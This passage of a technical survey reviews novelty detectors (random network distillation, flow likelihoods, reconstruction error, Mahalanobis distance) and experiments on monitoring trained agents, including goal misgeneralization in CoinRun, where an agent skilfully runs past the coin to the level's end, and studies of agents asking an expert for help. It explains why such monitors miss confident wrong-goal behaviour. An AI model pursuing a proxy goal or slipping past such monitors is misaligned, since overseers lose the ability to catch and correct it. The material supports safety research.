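To compare the scores, Pecháč and colleagues recorded 2,700 states from one successful run of Montezuma's Revenge. They trained each detector on the states up to a given point and tested it on later ones. RND's score fell towards zero even for states it had not yet trained on. With the trained targets, the score stayed much higher for unseen states and rose sharply when the agent entered a new room.

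They also ran agents about nine times on each of ten games. These are the average rewards for some of them:

| Game | RND | Three versions with a trained target |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, levels with hard exploration | 0.25 | 9.40, 9.40, 2.55 |
| Jumper | 0.03 | 9.22, 9.76, 9.76 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 5.33 | 8.87, 7.76, 8.45 |
| Gravitar | 6.63 | 4.73, 5.89, 10.05 |
| Pitfall | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

These results measure exploration, so they are only indirect evidence of how well the novelty score would work as a warning. An agent can explore badly because its score is poor or for other reasons, and in Gravitar the ordinary random target did better than two of the trained ones. Higher sensitivity can also be a drawback. Pitfall's rooms look very similar and contain creatures that blink or move at random, and Pecháč and colleagues think this noise misled the agents by looking like novelty. A monitor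 with a more sensitive target might detect an ambulance's lamp, but it might also raise alarms for shadows and reflections.

### Uneven scores

The score can also be a poor guide to how often an input occurred in training. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation*, call this problem "bonus inconsistency" and describe two forms of it. Before training, every state is equally new, but RND's random weights give some states much higher scores than others. After long training, the scores no longer separate common states from rarer ones.

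Their method, DRND, uses several random targets. Each time a state occurs, the predictor trains towards the output of one target chosen at random. After n visits, the best prediction is the average of n random choices, which on average lies closer to the mean of all the targets as n grows. If f(x) is this prediction, μ(x) the mean of the targets' outputs and B(x) the mean of their squares, then

(f(x)² − μ(x)²) / (B(x) − μ(x)²)

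has an expected value of exactly 1/n. The predictor thus stores an approximate count of visits in its weights.

Yang, Tao and colleagues compared RND and DRND on 100 random datasets, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same. Before training, the divergence between the scores and a uniform distribution was 0.038 for RND and 0.007 for DRND. After training, the divergence between the scores and 1/√n, a standard bonus in theories of exploration, was 0.095 for RND and 0.048 for DRND.

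Counting visits more accurately doesn't determine which inputs the network should treat as the same. In a further test, Yang, Tao and colleagues used 100 categories and gave each its own input unit, so every category was equally different from every other. Camera images of ambulances and white cars aren't separated this way, so thousands of visits to white cars can make an ambulance look well visited too. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025), which draws the target's output from a normal distribution, acknowledges a related limit in its theory, which treats the targets of different states as independent even though a real network may give similar states similar distributions.

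### The dispute over unfamiliar actions

The longest argument about RND's sensitivity comes from offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns only from a fixed dataset and tends to overestimate the value of actions that the data don't cover. *Offline Reinforcement Learning as Anti-Exploration* (Rezaeifar, Dadashi and colleagues, 2021) proposes subtracting a novelty score from the value of each action, so that the agent stays close to actions in the data. The score must then depend on the state and the action together.

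Rezaeifar and colleagues found that RND was "not discriminative enough" to separate the dataset's state–action pairs from others in continuous control, where an action is a list of numbers such as joint torques. They suggested that RND had worked in games because random convolutional networks extract useful features from images, and that this might not apply to robot joints. They used an autoencoder's reconstruction error instead.

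Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, repeated the experiment and got the opposite result. In recordings of a simulated walking robot, they replaced the actions with random ones or added noise of various sizes. RND separated the altered actions from the originals about as well as an ensemble of 25 value networks. They found that the predictor in the earlier study's code had two fewer layers than its target and may have been unable to copy it even on the training data. But the earlier paper didn't list its final settings, so they couldn't be certain that this explained the difference.

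When they added RND to a full learning agent, it still performed poorly. They suspected that the agent could not find the actions with low scores, even though RND identified them correctly. To test this, they removed the value estimates and trained the agent only to lower its RND score, apart from a small bonus for random behaviour. When the target received the state and action concatenated, the agent's scores stayed far above those of the recorded actions. In a small example with two-dimensional actions, the gradient of the score pointed in erratic directions except close to the best action.

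The remedy was a different way of combining the inputs, called feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM). The target processes the action, and the state sets a scale γ(s) and a shift β(s) for its hidden units h:

γ(s) ⊙ h + β(s),

where ⊙ multiplies the lists entry by entry. With this target, the slope became smooth and the agent learned to imitate the recorded actions. The resulting method, SAC-RND, had an average normalised score of 85.2 on 18 datasets of simulated robots. The best competitor without an ensemble scored 73.6, and an ensemble method with up to 50 networks also scored 85.2. On a set of mazes, SAC-RND averaged 76.6, compared with 83.6 for the ensemble method of Ghasemipour and colleagues.

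Nikulin and colleagues made a good case that the original verdict was too harsh, but their results also show that performance depends heavily on design. On six datasets, with the same FiLM target, the average score ranged from 67.3 to 99.9 depending on how the predictor combined state and action. They also observed that a predictor larger than its target sometimes copied it well even on unfamiliar inputs, which removes the novelty signal. Burda and colleagues had considered this objection in 2018 and concluded from their digit experiment that ordinary training doesn't overgeneralise in this way.

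In 2024, Yang, Tao and colleagues reported a further gain from DRND, which averaged 86.0 on the robot datasets and 76.0 on the mazes. For SAC-RND they quoted 82.6 and 60.9, from a later paper by the four researchers who had introduced the method. Those researchers had first reported 76.6 on the mazes, and DRND has no advantage over that earlier figure.

None of these experiments tests a blind spot. A random action differs from a recorded one in many joints at once, so a detector can separate them without being sensitive to small details. For the driving agent, "keep driving" beside a large white vehicle is a familiar action in a familiar-looking state, so a well-designed RND on states and actions should give that pair a low novelty score.

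### Choosing what the target responds to

Work in 2026 has examined how the target network's output changes with its input. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella et al., 2026) fitted curves to separated clusters of points. Both an ordinary ensemble of ten networks and a version with random networks as priors became overconfident in the gaps between clusters. The random networks' outputs were nearly straight lines across the whole range, so the training points largely determined their values in the gaps too. In exploration tests, RND helped on two tasks but failed in a spiral maze. *Mitigating Overgeneralization in RND via Spectral Target Design* (2026) also redesigns the target, to keep the predictor from matching it too closely on unfamiliar inputs.

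Diaz-Bone and colleagues replaced the random networks with random waves, chosen so that the similarity between two inputs is approximately

exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²).

The length scale ℓ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. This falloff kept uncertainty high between the clusters. Their experiments used low-dimensional states rather than images, and they caution that simple smoothness assumptions may not suit richer inputs.

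If the ambulance's frame is 0.1ℓ from the closest training frame, ρ is about 0.995, and by the 1 − ρ² formula at most 1 per cent of the initial error remains. Making the length scale ℓ ten times smaller lowers ρ to 0.61, so up to 63 per cent can remain. But the same is true of a white car in unusual light whose frame is equally far from the training data, because ℓ applies to every direction in which an image can change.

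## Density models, reconstruction error and distance in feature space

RND detects unfamiliar inputs indirectly, through a network's failure to copy a random function. Other novelty scores try to measure familiarity more directly. A density model estimates how probable an input is. Reconstruction error measures how badly an autoencoder rebuilds the input from a compressed version. Feature distance measures how far the input's features are from those of the training data.

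Density models and autoencoders usually take raw images as input. Distance scores usually use features from a network trained for another purpose, so they cannot separate inputs that the network maps to the same features.

### Likelihood under a generative model

A generative model learns a probability density p(x) over its training inputs. An engineer can then flag as novel any input whose log-likelihood, log p(x), falls below a threshold. Bishop proposed this in 1994, and low likelihood seems like the natural definition of novelty.

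Normalizing flows make the calculation exact. A flow is an invertible network f that turns an image x into a list of numbers z of the same length. Training adjusts f so that, for familiar images, z looks like Gaussian noise. The log-likelihood is then

log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|,

where p_z is the density of the noise and the second term measures how much f stretches the space around x.

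Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a flow on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested it on photographs of house numbers. The flow assigned higher likelihood to the house numbers than to new CIFAR-10 photographs. The house numbers averaged 2.389 bits per dimension and the CIFAR-10 photographs 3.464, where fewer bits mean higher likelihood. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so the house numbers' log-likelihood was higher by about 3,300 bits on average. A flow trained on pictures of clothing likewise assigned higher likelihood to handwritten digits (1.833 bits per dimension) than to clothing (2.958).

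Two other kinds of generative model gave the same result. However, a flow trained on images of house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to images of animals and vehicles than to house numbers, so the effect was not symmetric.

### Why the house numbers scored higher

Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected that the problem came from the stretching term, which was much higher for house numbers. But it also occurred in flows that stretch every image equally.

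In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) traced this failure to how a common type of flow processes an image. Each layer hides some of the pixels, predicts them from the visible ones, subtracts the prediction, and multiplies the remainder by a scale factor. The log of that factor is added to the log-likelihood, but a large factor raises the likelihood only if the prediction is accurate. Otherwise the scaled remainder is far from zero, where the Gaussian density is low. If the prediction is within 0.01 of the true value, the layer can multiply the remainder by 100 and gain log 100, or about 4.6, for that pixel, compared with a factor of 10 and a gain of 2.3 if the prediction is only within 0.1.

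Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so a layer can predict a hidden pixel without recognising the object. The networks predicted hidden pixels about as accurately in unfamiliar images as in familiar ones. They were most accurate in large patches of one colour, which are common in images of house numbers. By the same reasoning, the smooth white side of an ambulance could raise a frame's likelihood more than a row of trees would.

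The flows had enough capacity to do better. Kirichenko and colleagues trained them to give one set of images high likelihood and another set low likelihood, and the flows learned to do so. Ordinary training does not include this objective, and many different densities fit the training images equally well but assign different likelihoods to other images.

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) offers another explanation, based on the difference between density and probability. A standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions has its highest density at the centre, but nearly all samples lie about √3072, or 55, units away, because there is far more volume at that distance. House numbers might likewise have high density but almost no chance of occurring. The paper proposes testing whether an input belongs to the typical set, the region that contains nearly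 all the probability. For a single image, this means flagging a log-likelihood that is unusually high or low. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) takes a similar view and argues that the failures don't prove the models' likelihoods are wrong.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, argue that the likelihoods are wrong. A distribution of animal and vehicle images should never produce a house number, even over infinitely many samples, so the true density of a house number under that distribution should be zero. They also consider the typical set an arbitrary choice, since other sets of the same size contain just as much probability.

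Their calculation shows how small the error can be. Suppose the true distribution gives equal probability to a million images, and a model moves 1 per cent of the total onto 10,000 impossible images, which should have none. Each impossible image then has a probability of 10⁻⁶, while each real one has 0.99 × 10⁻⁶. The model ranks every impossible image above every real one, although its average log-likelihood on real images has dropped by only 0.01. With only 100 impossible images, moving 0.01 per cent of the total is enough to produce this ranking, and the drop is 0.0001. Training that rewards likelihood on real images therefore provides almost no signal to correct such an error.

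Zhang and colleagues' account fits the driving agent's raw images well. The simulator contains no ambulances, so a perfect density model of its frames would give an ambulance zero density, provided the camera shows the markings. Better training could therefore, in principle, enable an image density model to detect the ambulance. It could not do so for a density model of the agent's merged features, because even a perfect one would give the ambulance the same density as a white car.

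### Density depends on the coordinates

Even a perfect density may not measure how unusual something is. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, start from the formula for changing coordinates. If an invertible function f rewrites x as f(x), the new density is

p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|.

Suppose x is uniform between 0 and 1, so that 0.1 and 0.9 have the same density. If an engineer records x² instead, the densities at those two points become 5 and about 0.56. The data contain the same information, but the first point is now nine times as dense as the second. Le Lan and Dinh prove that, under mild conditions, some invertible change of coordinates can give every point any positive density, and so rank the points in any order.

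They also construct an image in which nearly all the pixels are shades of black and about one in a thousand is white. The black pixels spread over a volume of 1,000 in colour space and the white ones over a volume of 1, so both have a density of about 0.001. A density score flags neither the black pixels nor the white ones, but it does flag one shade of dark grey that a person would hardly notice.

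Zhang and colleagues reply that a point with zero density has zero density in any coordinates, so changing coordinates cannot rank it above a real one. Le Lan and Dinh answer that adding even slight Gaussian noise to the images makes every density positive. Zhang and colleagues concede that nobody can test whether two sets of real images overlap.

Dividing by a second density removes the dependence on coordinates, because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities in the ratio p(x)/p_background(x) by the same factor, which cancels. The background model is a guess about what anomalies look like. Ordinary traffic photographs would include ambulances, so the ratio could flag them if the background model were trained on those photographs, but an engineer who has them no longer depends on the simulator alone.

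Li and colleagues make the same point with Bayes' rule. The probability that x is out-of-distribution depends on p(x | OOD)/p(x), and p(x) alone doesn't determine this ratio. In their example, familiar and unfamiliar data follow normal distributions with means 0 and 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. If lower density means a higher novelty score, the true density of the familiar data gives an AUROC of about 0.86. Moving the model's mean far to the left makes it fit the familiar data very badly but raises the AUROC to about 0.92, because the novelty score then increases with x.

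### Where likelihood stands now

As of 2026, likelihood is still widely used despite these problems. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) calls it a central paradigm for detection with generative models, and *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) attempts to repair it.

Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, repeated the original comparison with flow matching, a modern way to train flows, and tested several corrections. These are some of the AUROCs:

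| Score | Trained on animals and vehicles, tested on house numbers | Trained on animals and vehicles, tested on faces | Trained on faces, tested on house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 0.105 | 0.496 | 0.179 |
| Typicality | 0.790 | 0.421 | 0.656 |
| Density of several likelihood statistics (DoSE) | 0.802 | 0.432 | 0.776 |
| Likelihood corrected for image complexity | 0.782 | 0.615 | 0.077 |
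| Likelihood penalised by disagreement among five models (WAIC) | 0.332 | 0.450 | 0.449 |
| Test of the noise (SITN) | 0.946 | 0.671 | 0.986 |

An AUROC of 0.105 means the score ranks house numbers as more familiar than real test images almost nine times out of ten. The corrections help on the pair of datasets that made the problem well known, but several have an AUROC below 0.5 on other pairs.

SITN, Bomatter and colleagues' method, runs the flow backwards to turn an image into noise, instead of using likelihood. If the image is familiar, the 3,072 numbers in that noise should look like independent draws from one normal distribution. SITN tests whether their values have the right distribution and whether they form patterns, then uses whichever result more strongly suggests that the image is unfamiliar.

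The method still separates faces from animals and vehicles poorly, and it sometimes flags familiar images with large plain backgrounds. Both of its tests pool numbers from the whole image, so a lamp that affects only a few of those numbers would probably change the score very little.

Better image generation has not solved the problem either. Li and colleagues tested a diffusion transformer, a type of model that generates images by gradually removing noise, using its training loss as the score. This loss approximates a bound on the likelihood. The model detected photographs of textures very poorly, though it did reasonably well on photographs of plants and animals. Among flows of different sizes trained on faces, those that assigned higher likelihood to new faces weren't consistently better at detecting other images.

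### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder consists of an encoder E that compresses an input into a short code and a decoder D that rebuilds the input from the code. Training on familiar inputs minimises

‖x − D(E(x))‖²,

and the same error then serves as the novelty score. The idea is that the network learns to compress only what it has practised on, so it should rebuild a white car well and an ambulance badly.

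The decoder may still rebuild the ambulance well. A code that can represent the edges, colours and patches in thousands of street scenes can often represent new combinations of them. Li and colleagues observed this in the diffusion transformer, which had trained on a large collection of everyday photographs. It often accurately restored photographs of unfamiliar textures after they added noise to them.

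Even if the decoder fails to reconstruct the lamp, the detector may miss the failure because the lamp's few pixels add little to the total error. Suppose an 84 × 84 frame has pixel values between 0 and 1 and a typical error of 0.1 per pixel. The total squared error is then about 70.6. If the decoder omits a seven-pixel lamp and is off by 0.5 at each of those pixels, the total rises by about 1.7, or 2.4 per cent. If the totals for ordinary frames are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 per cent, the AUROC is about 0.57.

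Measuring the error in small patches helps. An ordinary seven-pixel patch has an error of 0.07, while the patch with the lamp has an error of 1.75, or 25 times as much. But reflections and the edges of road signs can also produce large local errors. Local errors can still be useful when the background is predictable. *Generative Modeling for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Medical Imaging* reports that generative models located the anomalies that had caused a liver-segmentation program to fail. It also reports that mean squared error was less effective on abdominal scans than another measure of the difference.

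In reinforcement learning, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalization*, use reconstruction error to detect unfamiliar actions in offline learning. They add noise to an action a, have a diffusion model remove it given the state s, and compute

‖a − D(a + σε, σ, s)‖,

where D is the denoising network, ε is random noise and σ sets its size. A second model scores states in the same way. The threshold is a chosen percentile of the errors on the training data.

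On a task where an agent moves along a line, this score separated familiar from unfamiliar state–action pairs better than an ensemble, dropout or a variational autoencoder. It also beat the variational autoencoder on simulated robots. Wang and colleagues explain that the autoencoder's reconstructions were too smooth to be sensitive to unusual actions. Their complete learning method averaged 93.2 on nine robot datasets and the best earlier method averaged 93.0, so the direct detection tests are stronger evidence for the score than the agent's performance. None of these tests involves two situations that look alike but require different actions.

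### Distance in feature space

The most common feature distance is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input lies from the training data relative to how much the data vary in that direction. For a classifier, engineers compute the mean feature vector μ_c of each class c and a shared covariance matrix Σ, then score an input by

min over c of (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c).

Suppose two features vary independently in training, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A shift of 0.3 adds 0.09 to the score if it occurs in the first feature and 9 if it occurs in the second. The score is therefore better at detecting anomalies that change something nearly constant in training than those that change something that already varied a lot.

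Deep SVDD learns a feature space and scores each input by its distance from a fixed centre c in that space. It trains a network ψ to minimise the average of ‖ψ(x) − c‖² over the training inputs. Zhang and colleagues describe such methods as estimating the region the data occupy, rather than the density within it.

This objective pulls familiar inputs towards the centre but doesn't push unfamiliar inputs away. A network that mapped every input to the centre c would have a perfect training loss but couldn't detect unfamiliar inputs. Designers can restrict the network to rule out that case, but they can't ensure that its output preserves information about an ambulance's markings.

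### Indistinguishable and irrelevant features

Li and colleagues compared absent and under-weighted differences in two residual networks and two vision transformers. All four were trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes. The unfamiliar images were textures, plants and animals, and objects from classes outside the 1,000.

They trained a linear classifier on labelled examples of the unfamiliar images. A real detector never gets such examples, so they treated the classifier's AUROC on new images as an upper limit for detectors that use the same features. They attributed the gap between this limit and a perfect score of 1 to features that don't distinguish unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

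Li and colleagues chose the best directions by applying principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to the familiar and unfamiliar features together. They kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the Mahalanobis distance its highest AUROC. The gain averaged more than 10 percentage points across all the networks, and for the vision transformers it closed nearly the whole gap to the ceiling. They call the directions that only add variation "irrelevant features".

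Two methods that try to discount irrelevant features using familiar data alone, Relative Mahalanobis and ViM, gave the transformers little or no improvement.

A smaller experiment shows that distance in feature space can fail when the features don't separate new inputs from familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained a network to classify airplanes, cats and trucks, with 95 per cent accuracy, and then tested it on dogs. The features of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. The case closely resembles the ambulance example because training had not required the network to separate dogs from cats.

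Scores based on the classifier's outputs failed in a different way. Across 14 networks, Li and colleagues set the threshold so that 95 per cent of familiar images passed as familiar, but on average more than 60 per cent of unfamiliar images also passed. The networks were also rightly unsure how to label some familiar photographs that showed several objects.

Epistemic uncertainty did not solve this either. Li and colleagues fitted an approximate Bayesian classifier to features from a trained network, using more and more pictures of airplanes, dogs and trucks. As the data grew, the posterior narrowed and the classifier got worse at detecting unfamiliar images, approaching the performance of one with no posterior. With unlimited data, the posterior would shrink to a point and epistemic uncertainty would vanish, although unfamiliar images would still exist. The experiment modeled uncertainty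 only in the last layer, and an ensemble with separate encoders might lose less. Disagreement among Kirsch's digit networks also shrank, but they still ranked unfamiliar images well.

### The case for these detectors

Feature-based detectors have achieved strong results on standard tests. Kirichenko and colleagues trained flows on features from a network pretrained on ImageNet instead of on raw images. For flows trained on faces or house numbers, the AUROC was close to 1. For flows trained on animals and vehicles and tested against house numbers, it was 0.73, far better than on raw pixels. Li and colleagues agree that larger networks and broader pretraining generally help, and that combining distances with output scores improves the detection of textures.

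These gains matter for a robot that may encounter something clearly unfamiliar, such as a giraffe. They come from networks that learned many distinctions beyond those the immediate task needs. But Li and colleagues found that progress is slow when unfamiliar images resemble familiar ones. For objects from classes outside ImageNet's 1,000, the ceiling was more than 5 percentage points below a perfect AUROC even with their largest network, which was pretrained on internet-scale data, and the best ordinary detector scored below that ceiling. Some of the highest scores also came from networks whose pretraining data included the collection that supplied the "unfamiliar" images.

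Test results can depend on image details unrelated to the objects. Bomatter and colleagues cite a diffusion-based detector by Heng and colleagues that separated animals and vehicles from faces with an AUROC of 0.999 when the researchers enlarged the smaller images. Enlarging blurred those images, and the detector could pick up the blur. When the researchers shrank the larger images instead, the AUROC fell to 0.502.

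### From image classifiers to agents

The argument from equal features applies unchanged to agents. The dependence of density on coordinates also applies, and may be a bigger problem. A robot's observation can combine joint angles, speeds and forces, and a nonlinear change in how any of them is recorded can change which states look rare.

Li and colleagues studied classifiers, which are trained to separate up to 1,000 labelled classes. An agent's training rewards it for separating situations that differ in value or in the best action, which may require far fewer distinctions. This suggests that agents have more indistinguishable features, but the experiments don't measure that. The 10-point gain from better weighting could also be larger or smaller for an agent.

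An agent also has no labelled classes for computing the means μ_c. An engineer could use one mean for all training states or one for each action, and this choice would affect which states count as far away. With one mean per action, an ambulance would be compared with the average of all situations in which the agent keeps driving, and most of those look less like an ambulance than a white car does.

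The results on likelihood may be too pessimistic for agents that don't use images. Kirichenko and colleagues found that flows gave familiar data higher likelihood than unfamiliar data on several tables of measurements, where each column already describes something meaningful. A density model could therefore work well for a robot that receives a short list of sensor readings. But the readings would still have to differ between the safe and the dangerous case, and the three numbers in Ramakrishnan and colleagues' version of Catcher don't.

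## Experiments on trained agents

Researchers tested most of the detectors described so far on image classifiers or on agents exploring a game. Neither kind of test shows whether a signal rises when a competent agent confidently does the wrong thing. A more direct test uses CoinRun, a simple platform game.

### Running past the coin

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin, which ends the level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained a PPO agent on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always next to the wall at the far right. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still handled the obstacles and monsters well, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

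This failure is called goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its skills in the new environment but uses them to pursue a goal that matched the intended one only during training. "Go right" and "get the coin" earned the same reward on every training level, so the reward did not distinguish between the two goals.

Langosco and colleagues also give a formal way to tell this failure from a simple breakdown. For a path τ that the agent took, they compute

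p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R),

which averages the probability of the path over all the goals R an agent might have, weighted by a prior η(R). A second quantity, p_dev(τ), does the same for simple rules that react only to the square ahead. Low reward together with p_agt > p_dev counts as goal misgeneralization. In a small grid world, they constructed paths that led efficiently to the goal's old position. These had a 0.9999 probability of coming from a goal-directed agent, exactly the same as paths to the real goal. Paths that wandered at random had a probability of only 0.07. A monitor that looks for erratic behaviour might therefore catch the wandering agent, but not the one heading efficiently for the wrong place.

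The same failure occurs outside CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then had it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they replaced the expert with a partner that took a wrong order, the agent kept following it and kept losing points. The agent's input included its past rewards, so it received evidence of its mistake but didn't use it.

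### Does the coin affect the network?

The CoinRun agent's network computes a policy and an estimate of future reward from a shared convolutional encoder. Langosco and colleagues compared the reward estimates for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin. The estimate was much higher near the end of the level, but the coin made no discernible difference.

They then made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept going right, although its value estimate was highest just before the wall. The agent's value estimate and action probabilities relied on different substitutes for the coin, so a warning based on one could behave differently from a warning based on the other.

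Other results suggest that the coin had a slight effect. Langosco and colleagues' agent missed the coin less often than a policy would if it couldn't detect the coin and hit it only by accident. When they mapped which pixels influenced the reward estimate, the end wall stood out most, but the coin occasionally stood out too.

Shah and colleagues found no such effect in their replication, which used a different learning algorithm and an agent with memory, and averaged results over ten training runs. When the coin was placed randomly, this agent earned almost the same reward whether the coin was visible or invisible, which suggests that it collected coins only by accident. Both teams also found that agents learned to seek the coin when its position varied moderately during training.

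None of these tests examined the encoder's features directly. The features can still represent a coin even if the policy doesn't use that information. Similarly, the maze agent of Halvagal and colleagues chose different actions at mirror-image positions even though it gave them similar features.

### Asking for help

Trinh and colleagues tested whether standard warning signals would make a CoinRun agent ask for help in time. They trained one PPO agent with the coin at the far right and a second, which stood in for a human expert, with the coin in random places. Whenever a signal crossed its threshold, the second agent chose the next action, and then the first agent continued. They ran each setting on 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins.

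Five of the signals came from the first agent's action distribution:

- the highest probability of any action;
- the highest logit;
- the probability of the action it actually took;
- the logit of that action;
- the entropy of the distribution.

Each threshold is a percentile of the scores recorded in training. With the 20th percentile of the highest probability, for example, the agent asks for help when that probability is lower than it was on 80 per cent of training steps. In the experiment, an agent with its threshold at the pth percentile asked for help on very nearly p per cent of steps.

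This close match suggests that the scores had almost the same distribution in the new levels as in training. If so, an AUROC comparing steps from the two sets of levels would be close to 0.5. Some similarity is expected because much of a test level looks like a training level. But the agent was evidently not much less sure of its actions overall, even in levels where it was about to miss the coin.

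Help improved the agent's results with all five signals, with no significant difference between the signals. But the agent asked for help at the wrong times, most often at the right-hand wall after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it came to a coin in the middle of the level.

Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent became uncertain at the wall because there was no coin and the level did not end as usual. That would mean its network responded to the missing coin in some way. But the agent's position could also explain the uncertainty. In training, the level ended as soon as the agent touched the coin beside the wall, so the agent had rarely stood at the wall with the game still running.

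### Novelty detectors and random requests

Because the action scores reacted too late, Trinh and colleagues tried Deep SVDD, a novelty detector. They trained one detector on raw screen images and another on the agent's features, taken from the layer just before the output. Both learned from observations the agent had collected during its own training.

The detector that used the agent's features clearly outperformed the action scores, while the one that used raw images barely did. If the main obstacle were information missing from the features, we would expect the opposite. However, Trinh and colleagues found no correlation between the feature-based detector's requests for help and the appearance of a coin in the middle of the level. It requested help throughout the level and seems to have improved performance for some other reason.

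A comparison with random requests supports this. An agent that asked for help with a fixed probability at every step did significantly better than one that used the action scores, and about as well as one that used the observation-based detectors. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests work because many of them come early, while the expert can still guide the agent to the coin.

If one expert action at any of the ten steps before the coin is enough to collect it, an agent that asks for help at random on 20 per cent of steps has about an 89 per cent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of getting such an action. An agent that makes all its requests at the wall has no chance. The number of coins collected is therefore a poor measure of detection, because an agent can collect many coins by asking at random, without detecting anything.

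### Is the coin missing from the features?

To find out how much better the agent could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two reference policies on the levels with random coins. At each step, these policies chose whether the agent or the expert should act, one using the screen image and the other using the agent's features. Neither would be available in practice, because both learned from the test environment. Both did far better than all the other methods and even outperformed the expert playing alone.

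| Input to the reference policy | Requests with a coin present | Requests with no coin present |
|---|---|---|
| Screen image | 11.4% | 0% |
| The agent's features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The policy that received images learned to ask for help when there was a coin. The one that received features tended to ask near ledges, whether or not a coin was there. Many of the coins in its training levels lay on ledges, so this was a good strategy even without information about the coin. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features don't capture whether there is a coin, and that any label-free method of asking for help based on them will be fundamentally limited.

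The request rates alone don't establish this. The second policy performed well by making requests near ledges, so learning a weak coin signal may have added little reward, even if the features contained one. The rates show that the features had different distributions with and without a coin. By the earlier bound, TPR − FPR ≤ d, the gap between 13.4 and 6.1 per cent requires a total variation distance of at least 0.073. But screens with a coin may differ from screens without one in other ways, such as the number of ledges, and the features could reflect those differences rather than the coin.

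Trinh and colleagues inferred what the features contained from how the policies behaved. Probing the features for the coin, with the rest of the scenery matched, would be a more direct test.

The evidence is clearer for Deep SVDD, the image-based detector. The first reference policy responded to the coin, so the screen images must show it. Deep SVDD received the same images but did little better than the action scores, so its score gave too little weight to a difference that was present in its input. The coin covered few pixels and was familiar from training, and only its position was new.

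So the experiment establishes an under-weighted difference for the detector on raw images and makes a missing difference plausible for the agent's features.

### Nineteen environments

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended this work with YRC-Bench, a benchmark of 19 environments: three grid mazes, eleven video games and five tasks for a simulated robot arm. In each, the agent had learned a set of training tasks and then faced altered ones.

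Each step under the expert's control carried a penalty equal to a fraction α of the expert's average reward per step. Danesh and colleagues varied α from 0 to 1 and combined the results into a single score, the area under the curve of reward against α. The methods that scored best were therefore those that switched to the expert only where the gain in reward exceeded the penalty.

The expert and the altered tasks weren't available during training, which made it hard to choose a threshold. Danesh and colleagues instead simulated the test, using the trained agent as the expert and a weaker version with less training as the agent that needed help. They then chose the threshold that worked best for this pair on the training tasks.

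The experiments covered 23 methods and more than 2,600 policies for asking. No method came first in more than three of the 19 environments. Random requests again beat more elaborate methods in several environments. Scores based on the agent's logits significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 environments, mostly video games and robot tasks.

That last result is weak evidence against novelty detection in general, because Danesh and colleagues tested only one novelty detector, with the software's default settings. The altered tasks also included larger mazes, harder levels and blocks in new colours. An agent that lacks the skill for a harder level may well be unsure what to do, which would favour scores based on its action probabilities. The agent that runs past the coin is skilled and confident, so those scores have less uncertainty to detect.

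Danesh and colleagues also trained reference policies on the altered tasks, with access to the expert. In 15 of the 19 environments, policies given the raw observation outperformed those given only the agent's features or action probabilities. Danesh and colleagues conclude that an agent trained only to perform tasks on its own does not acquire uncertainty information that is both helpful and easy to extract.

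This supports the idea that an agent's features lose useful information, or at least make it harder to use. But it doesn't show that an ordinary novelty detector would do better with raw observations, because the reference policies learned from reward which details mattered, and a detector trained without labels has no such guidance. In CoinRun, raw images helped the reference policy ask at the coin but did little for Deep SVDD.

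The comparison also revealed a problem with the methods themselves. Choosing the threshold under real test conditions made little difference in all but two environments, one of which was CoinRun. Replacing the whole method with a reference policy brought large gains in 10 of the 19 environments. Danesh and colleagues attribute these gains to the simplicity of the usual rule, which compares one score with one threshold and can't express more complex strategies for when to ask.

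### A game with nothing hidden

A blind spot can also occur when the program receives the complete state of the world. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board that both can see. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty.

KataGo is an open-source Go program that learned mainly by playing against itself. Its network outputs candidate moves and an estimated probability of winning, and a search then examines possible continuations. Search is measured in visits, and with a few thousand visits per move, KataGo is far stronger than any human.

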